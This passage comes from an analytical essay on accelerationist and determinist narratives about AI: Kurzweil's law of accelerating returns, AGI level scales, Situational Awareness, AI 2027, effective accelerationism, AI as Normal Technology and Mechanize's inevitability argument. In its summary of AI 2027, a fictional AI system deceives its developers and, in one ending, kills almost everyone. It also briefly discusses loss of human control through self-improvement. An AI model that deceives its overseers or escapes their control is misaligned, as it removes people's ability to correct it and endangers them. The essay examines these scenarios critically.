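| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains and machines combined | Intelligence that spreads beyond Earth |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy everywhere | |

Each epoch uses the methods of the one before to create the next, so this is a stage narrative in the full sense. It is also teleological, because Kurzweil calls the sixth epoch "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe". He expects the fifth, in which people merge with their machines, to begin within several decades. He argues that these machines will be human even though they are not biological. But he writes that the singularity will also increase people's ability to act on destructive impulses, so its "full story has not yet been written". In his account, people can influence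 how the fifth epoch goes, but he does not suggest that they could prevent it.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that the driving force is a feature of any evolutionary process, biological or technological. Such a process uses its latest methods to make better ones, so its progress speeds up exponentially. Successful methods also attract investment, which raises the exponential growth rate itself. A particular method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, but then a new method replaces it.

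He supports this with a small model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Then dW/dt = kW for some constant k, so knowledge grows exponentially, as W = W₀eᵏᵗ. This result depends on the first assumption. If computing power rose only with the square root of knowledge, knowledge would grow roughly with the square of time, which is far slower. If it rose with the square of knowledge, knowledge would become infinite on a definite date. Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative because separate innovations multiply each other's effects. But later innovations may also be harder to find, which would slow growth.

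He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that it doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. For the other epochs he has only dates of important events, not measurements.

### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil claims that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate prevailing when it began. Call that rate one year of progress per calendar year, and let it double every decade. If each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, the century's total is

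10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

If each decade counts at its starting rate, the total is 10 × (1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512) = 10,230 years, exactly half the total at its final rate. A rate that rises smoothly gives about 14,800. Kurzweil's figure therefore fits the method that gives the highest total, counting each decade at its final rate. His claim that a century's worth of progress will take only 25 years fits the same method, since 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100. With smooth growth it takes about 30.

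He adds that this is about a thousand times the progress of the twentieth century. That follows from the doubling alone, because ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. Adams had assumed the same rate of doubling for the nineteenth century.

*How Much Progress?*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, disputes the idea that progress doubles every ten years. With such doubling, each decade adds as much as all earlier time put together. The post concludes that the years from 1992 to 2002 would have to equal everything since a million years BC, which it finds unbelievable. Kurzweil's view that doubling took longer in the distant past partly answers this objection. But he also estimates that the whole twentieth century brought about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, which is the figure that ten-year doubling throughout the century gives. By the same arithmetic,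 the 1990s brought as much progress as the previous ninety years, which included the aeroplane, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer.

The main difficulty with the claim that the rate of progress doubles every ten years is that nobody can measure a "year of progress", so nobody can check whether the rate has doubled. Bess's *Appendix L* raises a weaker objection, that the claim implies infinite progress. It starts from Kurzweil's remark that the next twenty years' worth of progress will take fourteen years and the twenty after that only seven. If the times kept halving, they would add up to 28 years and progress would become infinite in 2028. But if the rate grows smoothly and doubles every ten years, successive twenty-year blocks of progress take about 12.5, 6.6 and 4.5 years, and although the times keep shrinking, progress never becomes infinite.

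### Milestones, logarithms and S-curves

Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration over billions of years is a chart of major events. One axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the other shows how long it took for the next one to follow. Both scales are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the number of years by ten. The events fall close to a straight line, from the first life, which came two billion years before the first complex cells, to the personal computer, which came fourteen years before the World Wide Web.

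The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re*, asked whether this was a game of connect-the-dots with arbitrarily chosen milestones. Kurzweil answers that he gets the same line by combining fifteen lists, including those of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. He adds that the physicist Theodore Modis found the same pattern after grouping the events into 28 clusters. This is a good reply to the charge that he picked events to suit himself, but it does not address a bias that all the lists may share. Everyone who wrote them lived at about the same time, and people divide the recent past more finely than the remote past.

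The chart would slope downwards in any case, because every event on it except the latest has a successor that also lies in the past. The gap after an event a thousand years ago can therefore be at most a thousand years, and the gap after an event ten years ago at most ten. Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, argues that such a chart puts the singularity at the present whenever someone draws it. A historian in 1500 with a detailed list of recent events could have drawn a similar line toward 1500.

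Kevin Drum made a related point in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), asking why the singularity was not already at hand if the line continued to the present. Kurzweil replied that a logarithmic chart cannot validly be extended that way. He is right, because a logarithmic scale never reaches zero and so does not include the present. But then the line cannot show what comes after the present either, and his forecast has to rest on the trends in computing. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) told Kelly that he had never meant a point of infinity, but something like the event horizon of a black hole, past which outsiders find it difficult to see. This answers the objection about infinity but not the one about timing, since the difficulty of seeing ahead is not new either.

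Kurzweil cites Modis's work in support, but Modis rejects the conclusion. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* he argues that natural growth that looks exponential always turns out to follow an S-curve, rising steeply and then flattening. Kurzweil accepts this for single technologies but says that new ones take over as old ones fade. Computing had already moved from electromechanical machines through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. This record supports him, but it does not guarantee another transition, and his theory does not explain why the next technology should always be ready in time.

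In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis later tried to settle the matter with data. By his reckoning, an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but none appeared. On an S-curve, the next one would come around 2033, perhaps as a cluster of advances that includes AI. Much depends on what counts as a milestone, because if the AI systems of the mid-2020s are one, it came later than the exponential trend implied but earlier than the S-curve did.

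### The dates so far

Kurzweil has also made dated predictions, and some have come due.

| Prediction | His date | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers that read and understand text | 2010s | Roughly right, a few years late |
| Detailed understanding of every brain region | About 2025 | Missed |
| Effective software models of human intelligence | Mid-2020s | Very capable software, but not modelled closely on the brain |
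| Devices that make almost any product from cheap materials | 2020s | Far off |
| Computers pass the Turing test, with intelligence indistinguishable from a person's | By 2029 | Close in many tasks, short in others |
| The singularity | About 2045 | Too early to judge |

Kurzweil's predictions have held up best on AI. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though they are still uneven and fall short of professionals at much other work. Even so, his date of 2029 for human-level AI looks like a much better guess than it did in 2010, when Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

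Kurzweil's reasons have held up less well than his date. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* finds that he reached 2045 largely by extending hardware trends and guessing how much computation it would take to transform society. It also notes that he never showed that the software would arrive in time. He expected it to come mainly from scanning and copying the brain. Instead, developers trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, which his 2001 essay had mentioned as a less compelling route. Cheap computing made that training possible, so its success supports the trend in computing but is hardly evidence for the six epochs.

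Good's mechanism has partly begun. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, but people still direct the work. Whether this becomes an explosion depends on step 4, in particular on whether each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

### A conditional and a law

Good argues that if people build such a machine, an explosion will follow. Popper thought scientific predictions normally take this conditional form. Someone can accept the argument and still try to prevent the explosion by not building the machine. Chalmers makes this explicit by listing disinclination and active prevention among the "defeaters" that could stop an explosion.

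Kurzweil describes history as already following a course, and says that his first book presented a future "headed inevitably toward machines greatly exceeding human intelligence". In his account, individual decisions cancel out. He writes that every point on his curves represents "an intense human drama of innovation and competition", and he finds it remarkable that such chaotic processes produce such smooth trends. But almost everyone in those dramas was trying to make computers faster. In Popper's terms, Kurzweil mistakes a trend for a law, because the smoothness shows that it mattered little which of them succeeded, but not what would happen if governments and companies tried to slow down together.

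Vinge starts with a conditional claim and argues that competition will cause its condition to be met. Critics can accept his claims about machine intelligence and still answer him by showing that rivals can sometimes agree to hold back.

The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, kept the idea of an intelligence explosion but gave no date for it. It suspected that AI depended on new insights into software rather than on Moore's Law, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip. It wanted to make the consequences good and observed that "if the outcome were predetermined there would be no point in trying to intervene".

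## Levels, timelines and manifestos in today's AI debate

I. J. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil wrote about machines that nobody had yet built. Since 2023, many of the people describing the next stage have been building it, funding it or trying to stop it. Their schemes differ in how much they leave to human choice, both in whether the next stage arrives and in how it affects people if it does. An author can be certain about one and open about the other.

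### Company scales

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated AI systems by performance and by generality. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "competent" one matches at least half of skilled adults, an "expert" one at least 90 percent, a "virtuoso" one at least 99 percent, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Morris and her colleagues classed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and the chatbots of 2023 as emerging AGI.

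"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy on a separate scale from capability, running from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to an agent that acts by itself. More capable systems make more autonomy possible, but people decide whether to grant it, and the paper argues that less autonomy would often be the better choice. A hospital could keep a virtuoso diagnostic system as a consultant, with a doctor making the decisions.

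OpenAI's scale doesn't separate the two. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists its five levels:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can help with invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organisation.

According to PYMNTS, OpenAI showed the scale to its employees on 9 July 2024 and planned to share it with investors. It placed itself at Level 1 but close to Level 2, where it said a system could solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate. A Level 3 system could act on a user's behalf for several days.

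Levels 1, 2 and 4 describe abilities, while Level 3 also depends on someone giving the system access to accounts, files and money. On this scale, more autonomy looks like progress, and a company that builds a very capable system but limits what it can do on its own looks stuck at Level 2. Systems also need not reach the levels in order, since AlphaFold already helps inventors without acting for anyone.

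Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI falls on OpenAI's five-level scale. OpenAI defines AGI as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", but none of the levels is called AGI. A system that could do the work of a whole organisation would probably have passed that point already, so the scale seems to continue beyond AGI without marking it.

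Anthropic has gone further and charted its own position on a scale of automation levels in AI development. The line for Level 4 was rising and Level 5 was still at zero, which some readers took as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. In a September 2026 note, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected that handing a task to AI, automating a whole process, speeding up progress and setting off an explosion are different things, and that none of them guarantees the next. He pointed to the many software teams that now have AI write nearly all their code. They release products moderately faster but still need engineers.

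### Timelines that end in superintelligence

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put dates and numbers on AI's rise through levels of ability. He compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschool child, GPT-3 to a primary-school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a clever high-school student. He attributed the improvement mainly to growth in "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model multiplied by gains in the efficiency of the algorithms. Each had been growing about 3.2-fold a year, so the product grew about tenfold a year.

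Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to grow roughly a hundred thousandfold between GPT-4 and the end of 2027. He inferred that another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 could produce AI able to do the work of an AI researcher. In his quantified version of Good's intelligence explosion, companies could then run many millions of copies and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

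The weak point is the comparison of models to children of different school ages, which makes three models look like equal steps on a single scale. No measurement shows that the next jump in computing power will bring an equal jump in ability. But Aschenbrenner did name the conditions for his trend, as Popper's test requires, and he explained why they could not last. He projected that by about 2030 a leading training cluster would cost around a trillion dollars and use a fifth of American electricity. He thought that if AGI had not arrived by then, it might take much longer.

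He expected the United States government to take over the leading project by 2027 or 2028, and he argued that the democracies had to reach the next stage before China. In his account, people can choose who gets there first and how well they guard the technology, but they have little room to refuse that stage.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He wrote that humanity was already past the event horizon and the takeoff had started. He said agents able to do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, and predicted systems that reach new insights in 2026 and robots that do tasks in the physical world in 2027. The prediction for 2026 has held up well, since AI models solved several long-open mathematical problems that year.

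Kurzweil had used the event horizon of a black hole to describe how hard it is to see ahead. Altman's use of it more strongly implies that there is no way back, because nothing that crosses an event horizon can return. He gave evidence that AI was improving quickly but no argument that people had lost the power to stop. He left open what happens next. He wanted researchers to solve the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

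OpenAI's position has since changed. In a September 2026 post that Narayanan quotes, the company wrote that AI was not yet improving itself without human involvement. It thought that nobody should pursue such self-improvement until it could be done safely, and that the decision should depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices. The same month, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) reported in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk were backing calls to slow AI down. They suspected that the three men's reasons might be self-serving, but thought that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

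These statements are hard to reconcile with the event horizon, since nobody can postpone a stage that has already become irreversible. But they are not evidence of what the company will do. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) had already accused technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who could make it safe. A leader who asks for a slowdown can still be claiming to be one of those people.

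### One scenario, two endings

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, tells its story month by month. In early 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds an AI that programs better than any person. The company uses many copies of it to speed up research, and each new system speeds the research further, until superintelligence arrives around the end of the year. In the autumn, the company's staff find signs that their best system is deceiving them, and a small committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it.

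The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee continues because a Chinese rival is only months behind, and by 2030 AI systems have killed almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts the system, brings in outside researchers and builds a replacement whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives and prospers, but the few people who control the AI hold enormous power.

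The fork in AI 2027 gives readers a decision to think about, which Kurzweil's curves do not. But superintelligence arrives in both endings, so the committee's choice determines whether it is safe or fatal, not whether it is built. AI 2027 states that it aims for predictive accuracy and does not recommend either course.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* made the scenario look more definite than its writers thought it was. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement of November 2025, gives their median dates for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, faster and more cheaply. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks strong AGI is as likely as not to have arrived.

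| Author | Median in April 2025 | Median in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |

All three medians were later than 2027 even when the scenario appeared, though the authors regarded 2027 as plausible. Within seven months they revised their forecast to later dates, citing events and improvements in their forecasting model. They kept the same sequence because they still expected progress to speed up sharply once AI automated AI research. Adams, by contrast, offered his readers a choice of dates and invited physicists to correct him.

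In the same statement, the authors and their critics agreed that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science by itself. That forecast was too cautious if mathematics counts as science, because by 2026 AI models had discovered new mathematics by themselves.

### Markets and thermodynamics

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement that began in 2022 and wants technology to develop as fast as possible. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name Beff Jezos. He and a pseudonymous co-author claimed that thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, favours forms of matter that are better at capturing and using energy. They saw life, intelligence and capitalism as successive results of this tendency, and they urged people to work with it. They had no special attachment to biological life, so they could accept machines as successors.

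Their physics has a real basis. For matter in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature T, the probability of a particular sequence of events, divided by the probability of the exact reverse, is

e^(Q/kT),

where Q is the heat that the sequence releases and k is a constant. If Q is ten times kT, the sequence is about 22,000 times likelier to run forwards than backwards. The biophysicist Jeremy England used relations of this kind to study how matter with a steady supply of energy might organise itself, and the founders of e/acc drew on his work.

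But the formula compares each path only with its own reverse. A civilisation that builds superintelligence and one that decides against it both release vast amounts of heat, and neither history could run backwards, so the formula gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. Even if physics did favour an outcome, that would not make the outcome good. Nobody argues for nuclear war on the grounds that it would release stored energy very quickly.

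The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that technology and free markets reinforce each other in a "techno-capital machine" that leads to ever greater intelligence, energy and abundance. He thought technology could solve every material problem, including those it causes, and he listed regulation and caution among the obstacles.

Andreessen explicitly drew on the earlier stage narratives. He listed Kurzweil and the founders of e/acc among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism and called for accelerating technology to ensure the fulfilment of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make the broader claim that today's debates about AI grow out of 1990s science fiction, and Vinge in particular. Andreessen's own words document one such link,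 while Altman's title shows only that he knew the vocabulary.

Andreessen wants to ensure that technology follows the law of accelerating returns, but if this were a law, nobody would need to ensure that it held, and regulators could not stop it. His manifesto makes better sense as a claim that abundance will come if governments stay out of the way. Critics can then ask for evidence about particular rules and technologies, which they cannot do with a law of the universe.

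### Stages without a destination

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor set out the main rival account in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that people can and should keep control of AI as a tool, and that its effects will spread over decades. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they compare it with electricity and the internet.

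*AI as Normal Technology* divides the spread of a technology into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into products. In adoption, a person or business decides to use a product. In diffusion, whole industries change how they work. Narayanan's slides of the same name give software as an example. The language model is followed by a code editor with AI built in, then by people making simple apps for themselves, and eventually by software tailored to each user. A legal review in Jotwell uses the example of a new model, a legal research tool built on it, and the effort to persuade law firms to adopt the tool.

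These stages are ordered, and each prepares for the next, but they describe the course of any one technology, not the whole of history. The sequence has no final stage. Asked what follows the world they describe, Narayanan and Kapoor answer, "We do not know." They argue that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have prepared usefully for factories but could not have predicted electricity or computers. Popper made a similar point, that nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow.

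Narayanan and Kapoor also see room for choice in the gaps between the stages. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. Managers, professional bodies, courts and legislators can therefore affect the result. They call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, and accept that political choices could bring about very different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*.

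Their evidence for slow diffusion was mixed even in 2025. They noted that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of users chose one on a given day. Then OpenAI built GPT-5 to select the right model automatically, and use of thinking models rose sharply. A company could remove this barrier by redesigning a menu, so it was not the kind that lasts for decades. Their example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, is stronger, because new software alone cannot replace the institutions involved.

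The *AI 2027* team replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which denies that advanced AI will diffuse slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people can stay safe by controlling AI systems without first aligning their goals. Another critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, thought Narayanan and Kapoor were probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but disputed their predictions about forecasting and persuasion.

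Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in the guide that human ability depends more on tools than on biology. They also argued that trained teams with fairly simple software can get nearly all the accuracy available in forecasting, unlike in chess, where sheer computation gives AI a decisive advantage.

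Their view of AI that improves itself has shifted. In the 2025 guide, they explained that they hardly discussed such "recursive self-improvement" because the main limits on powerful AI lie outside the technology, in data, institutions and human habits. They thought the field was nowhere near it, but conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan wrote that the framework held "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement broke with the past. In September he wrote that humans could lose control in a fully closed loop, in which AI develops AI without people, and that regulators should target that loop instead of the amount of computing power.

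In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Its first question is how to measure progress toward self-improvement. In their early tests, AI agents attempted open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This fits with the successes in mathematics, because a proof is easy to check, unlike the value of a research paper.

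The authors also use "technological determinism" for the view that superintelligence will transform society by sweeping away every obstacle. They attribute this view to many AI company heads, and also to some of the industry's strongest critics, because those critics concentrate on slowing AI's capabilities. The label fits the critics only in what they expect superintelligence to do, because people who campaign to slow AI clearly don't think its arrival is beyond anyone's control.

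*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates claims about AI's direction from claims about its speed and scale. Much of the remaining dispute is about speed. In the 2025 joint statement, the *AI 2027* team agreed that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if strong AGI arrived and people deployed it within a decade, things would not be normal at all.

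### Teilhard again

The science writer Robert Wright returns to the older, grander kind of story in *The God Test* (2026), which adds AI to Teilhard's noosphere, the web of human thought around the planet. According to Undark's *The Case for the AI-Powered Global Brain* (2026), Wright regards each large AI model as a condensed version of human knowledge, so a noosphere full of them would be a "brain of brains of brains". Teilhard did not expect machines more capable than individual human minds.

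Wright explains the global brain's development in strictly material terms, but he thinks evolution could follow Darwin's laws and still have a purpose. Undark's reviewer, Anil Ananthaswamy, calls the idea of a purpose possibly the book's most contentious claim. It is also hard to test, because the fossil record would look the same whether or not natural selection served a purpose.

Unlike Teilhard, Wright doesn't expect the process to end well on its own. He wants people to get better at understanding one another's points of view, with help from meditation and from AI itself. Rozenshtein and Wright (2026), in *AI as Cosmic Reckoning, with Robert Wright*, add new forms of international governance to these remedies. Ananthaswamy notes that it is awkward to rely on AI models to save people from AI. Jacobin's *The Soul of AI and the Future of Humankind* favours scepticism and democratic control,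 and points out that Teilhard expected global communications to end hostility between nations, which has not happened.

The table ranks these schemes by how much they leave to choice, from most to least. The order is a matter of judgement, especially in the middle.

| Scheme | Does the next stage come whatever people choose? | What people can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI* | No such claim | Whether to build a system, and how much autonomy to give it |
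| *AI as Normal Technology* | No, and there is no last stage | Products, rules and habits at every stage |
| OpenAI's five levels | The company aims to reach them | Whether to climb, though the scale counts autonomy as progress |
| Andreessen's manifesto | Only if governments do not obstruct it | Whether to obstruct it |
| *Situational Awareness* | Very likely, while spending keeps growing | Which country gets there first |
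| *AI 2027* | Yes, in both endings | Whether superintelligence is safe, and who controls it |
| Wright | A global brain is coming | Whether it turns out well |
| *The Gentle Singularity* | It has already begun | Safety and who benefits |
| Effective accelerationism | The universe favours it | Whether to help or resist |

### Two studies of texts

Researchers have also looked for determinism in official documents and manifestos. In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach closely read the Chinese, American, French and German AI strategies and found that the four governments argued in much the same sequence. They placed AI in a long history of technological progress, described it as revolutionary and inevitable, and then argued that its uncertain effects called for national leadership.

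The study's most useful observation is that governments that call AI inevitable also commit large sums to bringing it about, which makes the prediction more likely to come true. The study can show that the documents share this structure, but not whether officials believed what they wrote or would have spent less without the story.

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Andreessen's manifesto, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on harms to marginalised communities. They asked the same questions of each text under four headings. Under "Determinism vs. Agency", they asked whether the text presented AI's development as inevitable or as something people could influence.

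They judged MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR all to be deterministic. They called MIRI "explicitly fatalistic" because it expects catastrophe without drastic intervention. They found that Andreessen rejects determinism in theory but has faith that markets and technology are the only route to prosperity. They thought DAIR treated AI as certain to deepen inequality unless people resist. The three also differed in whom they trusted to act, with MIRI relying on governments acting together, Andreessen on entrepreneurs, and DAIR on the communities that AI affects.

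The label "determinist" fits badly. MIRI's warning is conditional, and the global "off switch" it asks for would make no sense if the outcome were fixed. DAIR also makes a conditional prediction, and it holds that refusing to build a harmful system is a legitimate choice. If such conditional warnings counted as determinism, a doctor who says that an infection will kill the patient without antibiotics would be a determinist. Readers can tell the three texts apart by whom each author trusts to act, but not by a test for determinism, which gives the same answer for all of them.

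The sample also limits the analysis. One text cannot represent a movement, and the three texts are different kinds of document: one sets out a danger, another is a rallying cry, and the third is a statement of research ethics. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe their analysis as a snapshot and do not report checking whether other readers would reach the same judgements. They also see determinism in President Biden's 2023 order, which used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations to trigger rules, because it assumes that more computing power means more danger. That assumption may be wrong, but a government that sets a threshold is trying to influence what happens.

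## What "inevitable" means, and whether advanced AI is

Kurzweil's law, Altman's event horizon and the thermodynamics of e/acc all make advanced AI sound inevitable, and so do the warnings of people who dread it. The word "inevitable" covers several claims, and good evidence for one may be no evidence for another. Someone who calls advanced AI inevitable may mean only that somebody will build it one day, or may also mean that nobody can change when it comes, what kind of thing it is or whom it harms.

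### Five claims in one word

| Claim | Applied to advanced AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual arrival | Somebody will build it at some point | Everybody gives it up for good, or it proves impossible |
| Early arrival | Somebody will build it within, say, ten years | Ten years pass without it |
| No delay | Nobody can postpone it | A law, an agreement or a shortage of money pushes the date back |
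| Fixed form | It will be of one kind, such as agents that replace workers | Developers build another kind that competes equally well |
| Fixed consequences | It will affect people in the same way however it comes | Two countries adopt it and fare very differently |

An event that will happen soon will happen eventually, but few other inferences about timing and inevitability are safe. Astronomers expect a total solar eclipse over parts of Britain in September 2090, which nobody can postpone even though it is decades away. A bridge due to open next spring could still be delayed by a strike.

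People also confuse what will happen with what they ought to do. *The inevitability fetish*, an essay from the political left, separates three ideas that talk of inevitable AI tends to merge: that you can't stop it, that you shouldn't stop it, and that you should build and spread it as fast as you can. It compares AI with death, which nobody escapes. People still spend a great deal on postponing death, and hardly anyone concludes from its inevitability that it should come sooner.

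### Eventual arrival

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a careful version of the claim of eventual arrival, which he called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. "Possible" means compatible with physical laws and material constraints.

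His reason is that knowledge and tools improve overall, so even a technology that everybody neglects keeps getting easier to build, until a tiny effort is enough. Funding affects which capabilities come first. Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with endless work. Or people might continue doing research but never develop the technology that a capability requires, even though they could.

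In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg gives examples of old ideas that engineers eventually realised. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew centuries before anyone built a helicopter. In 1991, engineers finished most of a calculating machine that Charles Babbage had designed well over a century earlier. Such cases support the view that imagined technologies eventually arrive, but count against the view that they arrive early, especially since the workshops of Babbage's day could probably have made the parts. They are also a selected sample, because nobody keeps a list of old ideas that have never been realised.

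The conjecture applies to AGI only if AGI is possible. That seems likely, since human brains already do what AGI would have to do, and no known physical law limits that ability to living tissue. The conjecture also applies only if research continues, so it would predict nothing if a war or collapse ended research everywhere. A ban on advanced AI alone would not stop other research, so the conjecture implies that any such ban will eventually fail.

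That implication depends on the yearly chance of a breach staying above some minimum. If a worldwide ban has a 1 percent chance of being broken each year, the chance that it survives n years is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37 percent after a century and less than 1 percent after five centuries. Failure is certain in the long run, but it takes a hundred years on average. If better inspections make the yearly chance fall steadily from 1 percent, halving every decade, the chance that anyone ever builds the banned system is only about 14 percent. Bostrom bases the conjecture on the idea that progress makes neglected technologies easier to build. Progress may also make forbidden ones easier to detect, and the conjecture doesn't establish which effect is larger.

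Bostrom thinks the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, law and culture, individual choices, and chance. He also points out that people may obtain a capability and never use it. Sandberg thinks some possible technologies might be able to end the world, and that this is a good reason to try to stop the conjecture from coming true.

The claim that advanced AI will arrive soon needs different evidence, and current trends provide some. AI has advanced so fast that AGI within ten years is quite plausible. But those trends will continue only as long as companies keep paying for larger systems and governments let them, so they are evidence about what will happen if nobody intervenes.

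### The case from Mechanize

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, has made an unusually direct case for inevitability. In *The future of AI is already written* (October 2025), its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water eventually reaches the valley floor. The founders' argument has four premises.

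1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, so technologies become possible in a certain order, and independent inventors then find them at about the same time.
2. Societies that have no contact develop similar technologies, because a problem often has only one efficient solution.
3. Attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers a quick, overwhelming advantage that nothing else can provide.
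4. AI offers such an advantage, and in the long run AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them.

They conclude that full automation will come, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so.

They also concede that, for such a technology, "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", though they think we probably can't forgo one entirely. So they claim that AI will eventually arrive and that its form is fixed, but they accept that people may be able to delay it. They can't claim that its date is fixed, because the last part of their essay urges people to speed up automation.

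Mechanize's essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. Luke Drago points to this in *Technocalvinism*. He says AI companies are short of talented people, so Mechanize needs recruits to believe that the outcome is settled. He adds that anyone who really thought a cause inevitable would not need to work for it. He named the belief in a settled outcome after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who is saved before they are born, and argues that it excuses people from blame for what they build.

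That last point overlooks that someone who is sure a cure will come can still work to bring it sooner to help people who are ill now. The founders' commercial interest is a good reason to check their premises, but it doesn't refute them. Drago also has a commercial interest, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which develops AI that acts for individual people, the kind of product he recommends instead.

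### Inventions that arrive twice

Barnett and his co-authors give good examples of simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult separately found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

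Heilbroner used the same pattern as part of his case for a fixed sequence. It does show that few inventions depend on one person. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. This supports Mechanize on the narrow point that one company declining to automate work will probably not prevent automation. But Hall and Héroult were both trying to make aluminium, as Bell and Gray were both trying to send speech along a wire. Their cases can't show what happens when most of the people able to make something agree not to, and the sample leaves out anything that was never invented.

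Drago accepts that new technologies make further ones possible, so that many people notice the same opportunity at once, but he denies that this fixes the order in which technologies arrive. A society with a given stock of knowledge can put its effort into attack or defence, and nobody needs to make bigger arrows before making bigger shields. Sandberg similarly sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. Had vaccines come first, they would have prevented massive epidemics in the Americas.

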